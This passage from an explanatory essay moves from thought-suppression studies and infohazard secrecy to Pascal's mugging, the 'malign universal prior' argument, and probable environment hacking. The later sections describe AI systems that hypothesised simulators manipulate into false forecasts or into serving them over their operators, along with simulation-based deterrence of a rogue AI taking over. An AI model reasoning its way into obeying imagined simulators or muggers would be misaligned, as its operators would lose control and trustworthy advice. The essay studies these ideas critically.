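Psychologists have studied why it is hard to suppress a thought. For *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to sit alone and say aloud whatever came into their heads. Half of them spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they did, and then five minutes trying to think of it. The other half did the same tasks in the opposite order. The table shows how often, on average, the students mentioned the bear or rang the bell.

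| | While avoiding the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided it first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Thought of it first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Students who were trying not to think of a white bear thought of it more than once a minute. When they were later free to think of it, they did so about a third more often than students who had been free to from the start. Wegner and colleagues suggested that people avoiding a thought look around for something else to think about, such as a lamp or a table, and that these objects become associated with the bear and later bring it back to mind.

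They tested this in a second experiment, where the rebound was larger, at 34 thoughts against 15. They told another group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. This did not reliably prevent thoughts of the bear at the time, but the group later thought of it only 21 times, perhaps because a single distraction had left them with fewer reminders.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the rebound. A 2001 meta-analysis, also called *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate effect. The effect was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, although few of the studies included such people. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies and found an average rebound of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The rebound was no longer statistically significant once the analysis corrected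 for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

Wang and colleagues also studied people while they were still trying to avoid a thought. Those with no other task had the thought much less often than people who were concentrating on it, as one would expect. But those given a second task, such as memorising a string of numbers, had the thought more often than the people concentrating on it. Wegner had predicted this in a later theory. He held that avoiding a thought requires an effortful search for distractions and an automatic check for the thought itself. Stress or a second task interferes with the search, while the check continues and keeps finding the thought.

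Other experiments suggest that people can learn to keep thoughts out of mind. In one design, participants memorise pairs of words, then repeatedly see the first word of a pair while trying not to think of the second. They later remember the suppressed words less well than others they learned at the same time. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, Niczyporuk (2025) considers this finding more reliable than the rebound, but reports that it was not significant in a combined group of people with clinical or milder psychological problems. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023) reports that when people practised suppressing their own fears, the fears became less vivid and had not rebounded three months later. By then, however, they had faded no more than fears the participants had not practised suppressing.

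Part of the disagreement may come from the instruction itself. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) points out that someone told not to think of a bear might block out all thoughts, picture a pink elephant, repeat a tune or daydream, and that some of these methods work better than others.

"Do not think about it" can be useful advice to a calm person with a trivial thought. It is much less useful to people who are under stress or whose thoughts keep returning, and they are the ones who most need help. Someone afraid of the basilisk, unlike someone trying not to think of a white bear, may also feel unable to drop the subject until they are sure that dropping it is safe. Yudkowsky's warning not to think about blackmailers "in sufficient detail" is even harder to obey, because you have to keep checking how much detail you have reached.

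Niczyporuk reports that suppression appears ineffective in obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. Clinical guidelines for both recommend, as a first treatment, exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face the thoughts that distress them. People can learn to postpone ordinary worry to a set time and place. Neither method requires people to refute every variant of what they fear.

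### Silence or explanation

Keeping an idea secret protects people only if others do not already have it. According to Lewis and colleagues, if the likely attackers are few and expert, they probably know about an obvious weakness or will soon find it, so publishing it mostly helps the defenders. If the attackers are many and unskilled, some may not find even an obvious weakness on their own, and publishing it makes an attack easier for them.

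The amount of detail an attacker needs also matters. Public warnings gave al-Qaeda the idea of a biological weapon but not the ability to make one, so keeping the details secret was still worthwhile after the idea had spread. A shopkeepers' association can tell its members to bar their skylights without listing the shops that have not done so. Yudkowsky himself believed that nobody had the detailed knowledge that would make the basilisk's blackmail work. The more immediate danger was fear, and people needed to hear the objections to overcome it.

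Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being found. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who withheld part of a discovery in case someone misused it. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the findings that had made the discovery look dangerous. Until then, the secrecy had made it harder for others to check the claim or work on a defence.

Anyone who wants to keep an idea secret should do so before it is published. Roko could have kept quiet, or asked a few people privately whether his argument worked. Once he had published it, a conspicuous ban showed everyone that there was something worth finding. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether to release information draws attention to it and shows bad actors which methods experts fear most. Bostrom, quoted in LessWrong's article, advises that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though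 there were no hazard.

Yudkowsky might therefore have done better to leave the post up with the objections beneath it, though this could have frightened a few more readers in the first days. A guide for people who are already worried, like *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, is less likely to frighten new readers, since hardly anyone else has a reason to look for it.

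## Enormous threats with tiny probabilities

Someone who accepts every objection to Roko's basilisk may still give the threat one chance in a trillion, and then reason that the punishment is terrible enough for that chance to matter. The same reasoning applies to any large enough threat. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that one should live as though God exists, because heaven would be worth infinitely more than anything one gave up for it.

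### Two muggers

Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are mathematical notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

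Yudkowsky chose this number because of how an ideal reasoner might set its prior probabilities. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's prior probability halves with each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A story about wizards outside the universe needs a long program, so its prior probability is very low. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so raising the number of victims from ten to 3↑↑↑↑3 hardly lowers that probability. An AI system that reasoned this way might give the mugger's story more weight than the fate of the Earth. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

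Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back 2,000 times as much the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the man would repay 100 livres, and a much smaller chance that he would repay 20,000. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and would use them to keep any promise he made, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected value of this promise is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

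Yudkowsky objected in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that Bostrom's number is too small to cause trouble, because he would happily give a random stranger less than one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of having such powers. Bostrom's Pascal also makes an avoidable mistake. He lowers his estimate when the promise grows from 100 livres to 20,000, but then agrees to a single probability for any promise before hearing it.

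### How fast belief must fall

Suppose a mugger demands D and threatens a harm of size S. Write c(S) for the probability, in the victim's eyes, that paying would prevent the harm. If she maximizes expected value, she pays when

c(S) × S > D.

If c(S) falls more slowly than 1/S, so that S × c(S) grows without limit, the mugger can always name a harm large enough to make the agent give in.

Say he demands $5 and threatens a harm that she would pay $1,000 to avoid. She gives the harm a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so removing the risk is worth a tenth of a cent to her. Each time he doubles the harm, she lowers that probability by 40%.

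| Times doubled | Claimed harm | Her credence | Value of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1 in 1 million | $0.001 |
| 10 | $1 million | 1 in 165 million | $0.006 |
| 30 | $1.1 trillion | 1 in 4.5 trillion | $0.24 |
| 47 | $141 quadrillion | 1 in 27 quadrillion | $5.27 |

After he has doubled the threat 47 times, she pays, even though she is more sure than ever that he is lying. If she had halved her credence each time, her expected loss from the threat would have stayed at a tenth of a cent.

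Even a rule of that kind can fail. In Hiller and Hasan's (2023) *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal announces that his chance of receiving x days of bliss is always less than one in x million. No single promise then has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that he has 2ˣ colleagues, each silently promising the same x days. The total on offer is now far larger, but Pascal's rule still depends only on x, so the expected value again grows without limit as x increases, even if he gives the story about the colleagues one chance in 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal could switch to a steeper rule, but the mugger complains, with some justification, that Pascal is choosing his probabilities to get the answer he wants.

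### A mugger with no power

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer has a program that can ruin her victim and an excellent forecast of what he will do. Pascal's mugger needs only to know that his victim multiplies probabilities by stakes. If he threatens a large enough harm, she will conclude that she should pay him, even if she is almost certain that he is a fraud and is right.

Pascal's mugging can work without a mugger present. One reader of Yudkowsky's post remarked that "you can pascal-mug yourself" by wondering whether something you do will decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Hiller and Hasan's mugger asks the reader to imagine that he is secretly the next person they will talk to, and to give that person their wallet.

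The story also works without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a man in a pub asks for a pint and appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. This version is harder to dismiss because people sometimes have good reasons to act on small chances of disaster. Yudkowsky regretted that people had begun to call any appeal with high stakes a Pascal's mugging, even when the probability was not tiny.

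### Limiting how much anything can matter

If utility is bounded, a threat can matter only so much, however large the mugger makes it. Suppose the victim would pay $1 billion to avoid the worst possible outcome. She then refuses to hand over $5 for any threat she gives less than a 1 in 200 million chance.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate a drawback of bounded utility in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life is already very close to the upper limit. You can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you ten billion happy years or an hour of misery, and the second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. With bounded utility, you should choose the first, giving up a 50% chance of an unimaginably longer life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

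A defence against threats also needs a lower limit on how bad an outcome can be, which Beckstead and Thomas find even less plausible than an upper limit. An extra year of suffering does not seem any less bad when many others came before it. An agent near the lower limit would hardly care whether a catastrophe killed a trillion people or a trillion trillion, and would take wild risks for a small chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

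A limit on the total value of the world also makes present choices depend on remote events. If enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world may already be so near the limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) makes a similar complaint about events in ancient Egypt.

An AI system might not be willing to adopt such a limit. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that a system that wants as many paperclips as possible could protect itself from muggers by changing its goals. But it would judge the change by its current goals, and ignoring a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing every paperclip in the universe looks like a terrible idea by those goals unless the change would deter nearly all such threats.

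### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. If the victim ignores anything less likely than one in a million, she can dismiss both muggers without deciding how bad 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths would be. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she agrees that this would protect people from Pascal's mugging, but argues that it would not refute the case for prioritizing the distant future.

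The threshold has to be low, because few would say that a 1% chance counts for nothing. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, one charity saves one person for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which is ten people on average. But wherever the threshold lies, small risks can add up. Someone who faces a million separate dangers, each with a one in two million chance of killing her, has a 39% chance of dying, although each danger falls below a threshold of one in a million. Any large risk also looks negligible if one splits it into enough specific possibilities. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out in 10 seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on, and that each of these possibilities is vanishingly unlikely.

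Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, rather than each improbable outcome separately, and using those extremes only to break ties. This stops the answer from depending on how finely one describes the outcomes, but it leaves a sharp threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a chance of creating one if the first probability fell just below the threshold and the second just above it. A mugger whose story is barely credible enough to pass the threshold can also still ask for anything.

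### Doubting claims in proportion to their size

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for credence to fall as the stakes rise. Very few people can each control the fate of N others, so you should give yourself only about one chance in N of being one of them. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty and applies it in addition to the penalty for complexity. The N in the probability then cancels the N in the stakes, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. He can still make his story matter a million times more by offering evidence that is a million times likelier if the story is true than if it is false.

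This reason is less ad hoc than Pascal's rule, but it can make an agent impossible to convince. In the post's dialogue, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When the victim refuses, he tears open the sky and shows her the button he would press. She still refuses, because no human experience could overcome odds of a googolplex to one, and a misfiring of her own neurons will always be more likely. Later, a colleague discovers simple equations that fit all the astronomical data, but she has to reject those too because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

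When the numbers are merely astronomical, evidence can overcome the penalty. If the future of the reachable universe could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior probability that it depends on the people of Earth is about one in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain far more than that every second. Yudkowsky found the resulting state of mind odd but could not think of a better prior. The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* also favours extreme doubt about enormous claims, but accepts that an agent with such doubt may still take some long-shot gambles.

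### Muggers who cancel out

Several of Yudkowsky's readers argued that the mugger might instead kill his 3↑↑↑↑3 people only if you *do* pay, and that the two possibilities cancel, just as Pascal's God cancels against a god who rewards only atheists. Yudkowsky replied that an AI system would calculate both probabilities, and they would not necessarily be exactly equal. With stakes this large, the slightest difference would determine whether you should pay. The mugger's words are some evidence that he will kill the people if you don't pay, and he might have a record of keeping his promises.

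Hiller and Hasan defend a more careful form of the argument. By describing one remote possibility, the mugger gets his victim to count it and ignore all the others. Another stranger, for example, might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. The argument requires only that, from Pascal's standpoint, the remote rewards for paying are worth no more in total than the remote rewards for refusing, even if some possibilities have no exact opposite.

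They also deny that the mugger's request supports his story. Someone who could create quadrillions of happy days would seldom need a stranger's wallet. Suppose one in a million such beings would try to mug Pascal, compared with one in 1,000 ordinary people. The attempt then makes it a thousand times less likely that this man has the powers he claims.

This is the best reply to the man in the alley, because it uses what his behaviour reveals and requires no limit on value. But it depends on the details of the case. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the stranger who makes the argument concedes that perhaps Pascal should accept if the two totals did differ. A mugger who could show real powers and a plausible motive would make the totals differ.

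### Accepting the conclusion

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently extreme outcome can outweigh any certain outcome. The version for threats, as Russell (2021) puts it in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

Beckstead and Thomas show why the view is hard to avoid. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. You must refuse some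 exchange, however large the prize, prefer the last ticket to the first, or accept that a series of improvements can leave you no better off than when you began.

Wilkinson would accept the last ticket, since a view that avoids fanaticism has to turn down some attractive exchanges and may become absurdly sensitive to minute differences in probability. Russell disputes the arguments that rely on distant events, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism.

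Fanaticism has strange consequences in the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on for ever. The gamble's expected value is infinite, so a fanatic who has just played would trade her winnings, however large, for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises even for fanatics who do not maximize expected value. Under mild assumptions, these agents also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, and the same goes for avoiding infinite harm. A mugger could therefore threaten them with eternal torment instead of a huge finite harm.

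Even so, a fanatic doesn't have to pay the first mugger she meets, because she could spend the money on another long shot. In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, for example, a donor can give $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria or to fund speculative research on computing in the far future, which is the long shot. But there may be no best long shot. If the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum that defines an option's expected value doesn't converge, and she cannot rank her options.

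Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a middle position, on which an agent must prefer one option to another only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. This rule can still require some gambles. Nobody knows how much value the rest of the world contains, and given that uncertainty, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people can offer a better chance of reaching every level than saving one person for certain. However much the mugger promises, though, his offer cannot raise the chance of reaching any level by more than the tiny probability that he is honest. The agent may therefore refuse, but the rule also allows her to pay. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) likewise holds that a range of attitudes to such gambles is rational, and that only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite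 are irrational.

### A reputation for paying

The formula for when to pay treats the mugger as a single event, but anyone can easily tell such a story. If word gets round that the victim pays $5 each time, she may soon hear from 200 muggers a day and lose $365,000 a year. Hardly anyone will bother if she is known to refuse. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared the choice to a policy on blackmail, and added that constant false alarms would leave an agent less able to respond to a genuine threat.

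For most people this is reason enough to refuse. It does not protect an agent who places no upper limit on expected value, because the mugger can raise his claim enough to cover the cost of the policy too. In the example above, 62 more doublings would make a single threat worth more than $365,000 to her.

Deterrence doesn't help her either. A payer pays every mugger, while a refuser suffers only if a genuine one turns up. With a demand of $5 and a threatened harm of $141 quadrillion, refusing is cheaper only if a refuser meets fewer than one genuine threat for every 28 quadrillion muggers that a payer would attract. She could save her money for a more convincing mugger, but, as another reader observed, she would still be arranging her life around muggers. The number of muggers can decide the question only if making a threat larger eventually stops mattering, or if her belief in the threat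 falls fast enough as its size grows.

When the mugger is imaginary, the agent's policy does not affect how many muggers she faces, because nobody hears that she refused and she can invent another threat as easily as the last. She therefore needs a different defence. The cancelling argument is strongest here, because she lacks even the slight evidence of a stranger's word. Another of Yudkowsky's readers noted that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, bring disaster on a multitude of simulated people, but so might not typing it. An ideal reasoner might find a tiny difference between the two risks, but a human cannot estimate it and so has no reason to let it outweigh the known value of five dollars.

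## Imagined adversaries that distort an agent's beliefs

The victim in Pascal's mugging pays the mugger although she is almost sure he is lying. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and become almost sure that an adversary controls what it sees. This can happen without anyone threatening the agent. It then forecasts what the adversary would show it next and acts on that forecast.

Whether this happens depends largely on the agent's prior. A malign prior gives substantial weight to hypotheses in which another agent, who may not exist, shapes the evidence for its own ends. The bettor with the bribed tipster also had a bad prior, but she trusted a real person too much.

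### Hypotheses as programs

Most of the debate concerns the universal prior, which Solomonoff induction uses to predict a string of bits, such as the signal from a camera. Each hypothesis is a program that prints such a string, and a program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. To forecast the next bit, the predictor discards the programs that have already printed a wrong bit, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0.

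Suppose only two programs are left, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The shorter one has eight times the weight. If it prints 1 next and the longer one prints 0, the predictor assigns 1 a probability of 8/9.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a limit on the losses of predictors that mix hypotheses in this way. Say that a forecast loses one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. The mixture's total loss never exceeds that of a hypothesis with starting weight 2⁻ᴸ by more than L bits, however long it runs. If a 1,000-bit program describes the world correctly, the predictor will come to match it after losing at most 1,000 bits more than the program does. But the proof limits only the total, so the predictor could lose all 1,000 bits on a single forecast, by giving a probability near 1 to something false at a critical moment.

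No computer can run the ideal predictor, so real systems can at best approximate the universal prior. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a string by always choosing a next bit that the predictor considers no more than 50% likely. The predictor never learns to predict this string, so every predictor that a computer can run misses some pattern that a computer could generate.

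### Agents inside the programs

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that the universal prior is malign. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument with the task of predicting what somebody will type next. One program could simulate the typist and the room, another could simulate the whole Earth, and a third could simulate the universe from its beginning and then pick out the typist. Running time does not affect a program's weight, and the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now, so the third program may well be shorter than the other two. Much of its length would be code for picking out one person's typing.

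A fourth program could run a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print what the simulated typist types. The shortest program for a task is often roundabout in this way. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter must be typed ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A program of 1,000 letters would grow to 10,000. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. Typing exec takes 40 letters in the modified language, and the original program can follow in quotation marks. The shortest version of almost any program in that language is therefore exec followed by ordinary Python, and any safety features of the modified language no longer apply.

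If the fourth program has much of the weight, the inhabitants of the other universe partly control the forecast. They may want the people who rely on it to do something, such as build a machine that serves the inhabitants' goals. Their best plan is to forecast accurately until an important decision comes up and then forecast falsely.

Xu estimates how long such a program would be, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers have written those rules in as few as 6 bytes. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life might evolve, and 2 bytes to say where to read the output. The total is 16 bytes, and Xu gives a cautious range of 10 to 1,000. A description of someone making an important decision with the universal prior might take a million bytes. Every program that matches that person's data must be about that long,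 so specifying a universe full of schemers would take up very little of its length.

These are guesses, and nobody knows whether any 8-byte pattern leads to intelligent life. The comparison that matters is also between the best program with schemers and the best program without them, which is much finer than comparing 16 bytes with a million. If one of these programs is only 30 bits shorter, it gets a billion times the weight of the other.

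Xu argues that the schemers' program has a lead of about that size because they can ignore cases that don't matter to them. In a universe with a trillion cameras, one in a thousand of which guides an important decision, an ordinary program needs about 40 bits to single out one camera. Schemers who care only about important decisions choose among a billion cameras, so their program needs about 30 bits, a saving of 10. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and schemers can concentrate on predictors whose language makes the schemers' own universe easy to describe. Xu supposes that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, which saves another 20 to 30 bits. The total saving is between 30 and 40 bits.

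Xu argues that a program that forecasts honestly and later lies needs no extra code for the switch, because its inhabitants think of the switch themselves. The program therefore need not be longer than one that is always honest. Rival groups of schemers that want opposite things would not necessarily cancel out, because weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe could outweigh all the others. A hundred equal rivals could also agree that each would interfere 1% of the time.

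It is harder to explain how the inhabitants would know which part of their universe the program prints, since printing leaves no trace inside it. Xu suggests that they would look for places that are easy to describe, such as the cells that were alive at the start, and send their forecasts through many of them at once. A wrong guess does them little harm, but it also has no effect. If only one such civilization in a billion picked the right place, that would cancel about 30 bits of their lead.

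### An honest machine gives bad advice

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, tells a story that does not depend on the lengths of programs. Humanity has built a superintelligent machine that always tries to predict honestly. An alien civilization demands some of humanity's territory. People ask the machine how likely their president is to be satisfied in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any ordinary calculation, war looks better, because the humans would win and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust.

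The machine then reasons that short simulations of a machine like itself making an important forecast would take little computing power. A civilization could run millions of them for each real forecast of this kind, so the machine concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also finds a plausible motive for running one, which is to influence real machines that reason in this way.

Next, the machine estimates what the simulators want. It judges that human values are unusual and that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations, so most simulators would probably side with the aliens. They would show the machine a satisfied president if it had advised giving in and a dissatisfied one if it had advised war. The machine therefore predicts that giving in will turn out better. The humans, who are not in a simulation, hand over their territory.

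In the table, the president has a 90% chance in reality of being satisfied after a war and a 20% chance after giving in, and there are assumed to be a million simulations for every real case. The machine's chance of being the real one is then about one in a million. The last row weights each case by its importance, assuming the real decision matters a billion times more than a simulated one.

| Chance that the president is satisfied | War | Giving in |
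|---|---|---|
| If the case is real | 90% | 20% |
| If the case is simulated | 0% | 100% |
| The machine's forecast | 0.00009% | 99.99992% |
| Weighted by importance | 89.9% | 20.1% |

The simulators don't have to agree with each other. If 51% of simulations favour the aliens and 49% favour the humans, the machine estimates a 49% chance that war would satisfy the president and a 51% chance that giving in would. Its excellent analysis of the real war changes these figures by less than one part in a million.

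### Probabilities and stakes

Matolcsi finds two mistakes in the way the humans use their machine. The smaller one arises because the machine's beliefs about who exists differ from theirs. A farmer asks why anybody would simulate a poor man's life in such detail just to influence a prediction machine. This would be a good argument if he existed, but the machine's only evidence of him is one overheard sentence, which would be easy to fake. The farmer has much better evidence than the machine that he is not part of a low-detail simulation.

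Making the machine accept that people exist would not be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth might still take few resources compared with what the simulators could gain. The humans' larger mistake was asking for a probability at all. A real decision about the border settles the fate of a large part of the universe, whereas a simulated one affects only the resources the simulators have set aside for it. Anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should therefore multiply the probability of each case by how much the decision matters in that case.

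If there are a million simulations for each real case, and the real decision matters a billion times more than a simulated one, the real case gets a weight of one billion and the simulations get a combined weight of one million. The real case then has about 99.9% of the total weight, although its probability is only one in a million. In general, the real case dominates if the ratio of the stakes is larger than the number of simulations. If the real decision mattered only 1,000 times more, the real case would have about 0.1% of the weight, and giving in would again look better.

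Matolcsi gives the example of someone who thinks they are probably in a simulation that will soon end, and so might expect a farewell message in the sky. They should still refuse to bet $100 on it, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation were about to end and the loss would matter if it were not. Matolcsi therefore recommends betting as though one were in the real world, and not changing one's life because of the argument.

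The remedy works only for an agent that cares about consequences in general. A selfish person who is probably in a simulation has a selfish reason to please the simulators, and Matolcsi admits having no good answer for such people. Simulators could also raise the stakes by offering rewards in their own universe, as Pascal's mugger does with his happy days. Matolcsi replies that the simulators' universe must be larger than anything inside it, so decisions in that outer universe still matter most. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it assumes the agent can estimate the size of universes it has never seen.

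Matolcsi regards Christiano's argument as a special case of this one. If the universe is infinite, there are infinitely many real machines and infinitely many simulated ones, so the machine cannot compare them by counting. It needs some way to weight them, and the universal prior is one. The simulators then need to run only one simulation, provided they run it in a location that a short program can specify.

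### Probable environment hacking

An honest forecaster does harm only if people follow its advice, but an AI system that acts for itself could do harm directly. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a danger it calls probable environment hacking, in which a distant superintelligence simulates so many copies of an AI system that the system's most probable explanation of its experience is that it is one of the copies. The superintelligence can then determine what the system believes about its surroundings.

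Suppose engineers design a system to find out who is typing its instructions and do what those people really want. It looks for the cause of the keystrokes it receives. If it decides that it is probably in a simulation, it concludes that the simulator caused the keystrokes. It then starts working out what the simulator wants and serves the simulator instead of the people typing, even though its goal has not changed.

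According to Arbital, this would happen by default under three conditions. The system must reason about the causes of its experience. It must expect distant superintelligences to follow something like FDT and to care about what happens here. And its goals must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, so that false beliefs would redirect them.

None of these conditions requires a distant superintelligence to exist. According to the article, the immediate harm comes from the local system's own model of such minds. A real superintelligence would rather have the system believe in the simulations than have to run them, just as Roko's AI would rather let people worry than use resources to punish them. But while a basilisk needs a victim who is willing to give in, a system that would refuse every threat could still go wrong here, because as far as it knows it is only following its programmers'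 instructions. The article proposes that designers keep most AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences at all.

The idea began as a defence in August 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that people could use simulations to deter a rogue AI system. Nelson developed the proposal in blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), with a puzzle about two engineers who each offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed, but the other would accidentally build a machine that pursues only its own reward. Nobody can tell which engineer is which, so a coin toss decides who gets the job.

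Before the toss, the competent engineer promises that a friendly AI, if there is one, will simulate the selfish machine that the other engineer would have built, and give it the same inputs. The friendly AI will reward the simulated machine if it spares humanity and cut off its reward if it takes over. If the bad engineer wins the toss, the selfish machine cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. Taking over is worth 1 to it if it is real and nothing if it is simulated, while sparing humanity is worth 0.999 either way, so it should spare humanity if it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that it is simulated. For a machine that uses the universal prior, the simulation hypothesis could be about 10 bits longer than the alternative and still deter it from taking over.

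In 2004, Adam Elga described a similar case involving people. The villain Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, and that the duplicate will be tortured unless he surrenders. Dr Evil cannot tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, but was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson doubted that Elga would surrender in Dr Evil's place.

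Nelson gave the deterrent a small but not negligible chance of success and listed reasons a rogue machine might be immune to it. Its builders might have programmed it to assume that its world is real. Its goals might concern only things outside any simulation, or include refusing to let anyone manipulate it. If it evolved, it might act as though its world were real because that habit had been useful. Any of these traits would also protect a well-meaning system from hostile simulators. Nelson considered some of them irrational, because such machines would do better on average if they took the possibility of a simulation seriously. But that average includes simulated machines as well as real ones, and Matolcsi's calculation shows how much the answer changes if the real ones matter more.

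### Learning from predictions that fail

In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano doubted that a competent AI system would stay deceived. A system that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation will repeatedly predict the simulator's interference and be wrong. Christiano wrote that, after the hundredth failure, one would hope it could learn that it is not in a simulation. He would call it a failure of learning if it could not. A system with only a moderate suspicion would make a few mistakes, which people could correct as long as a few mistakes were not enough to cause a disaster.

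How quickly the agent learns that its world is real depends on how often it expects simulators to interfere. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one in favour of being in a simulation, and expects interference in one important decision out of ten. Each important decision without interference multiplies those odds by 0.9, so after about 130 of them the agent should think its world is more likely real than simulated.

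One reply on the same page is that the simulations may exist. If a superintelligence is running a million copies, a system that believes it is probably a copy is not mistaken, and a method that removes only false beliefs will not help. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, adds that once simulators have interfered in a simulation, they can shut it down and use the same computers for a new one that starts from a later moment in an undisturbed history. About a million simulated agents will then always remember 130 quiet decisions, so the odds that an agent is simulated do not fall.

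Wyeth answers that this cannot go on forever. The simulators' program also has to specify when they will interfere. A short program can pick out only moments with short descriptions, and there are a limited number of these, so they become rarer as time passes. The agent should eventually learn that nobody will interfere, but it might remain suspicious for many years, particularly around important decisions.

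A reviewer of Xu's post made a related argument from the guarantees for Solomonoff induction. With enough data, the universal prior predicts at least as well as any program a computer can run, in any world a computer could generate. Schemers who give false forecasts lose weight, so in the long run they have no influence. But the reviewer noted that the guarantee fails when the world reacts to the predictor's output, such as when people act on the forecasts. Another commenter pointed out that some important decisions bring no feedback, and schemers could lie only about those. The humans in Matolcsi's story will never find out what would have happened if they had gone to war, so the machine is never penalised for the false half of its forecast.

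### A prior that nobody can use

If no computer can run the ideal predictor, nobody in an ordinary universe bases decisions on it, and schemers would have no one to influence. They might target people who use an approximation instead, but anyone building a practical predictor wants answers soon and would give little weight to a program that has to run an entire universe before it prints anything. Critics add that the schemers would need to predict a predictor that is predicting them. A simulation that contains its own simulator always lags behind what it simulates, so the schemers would learn what to print too late.

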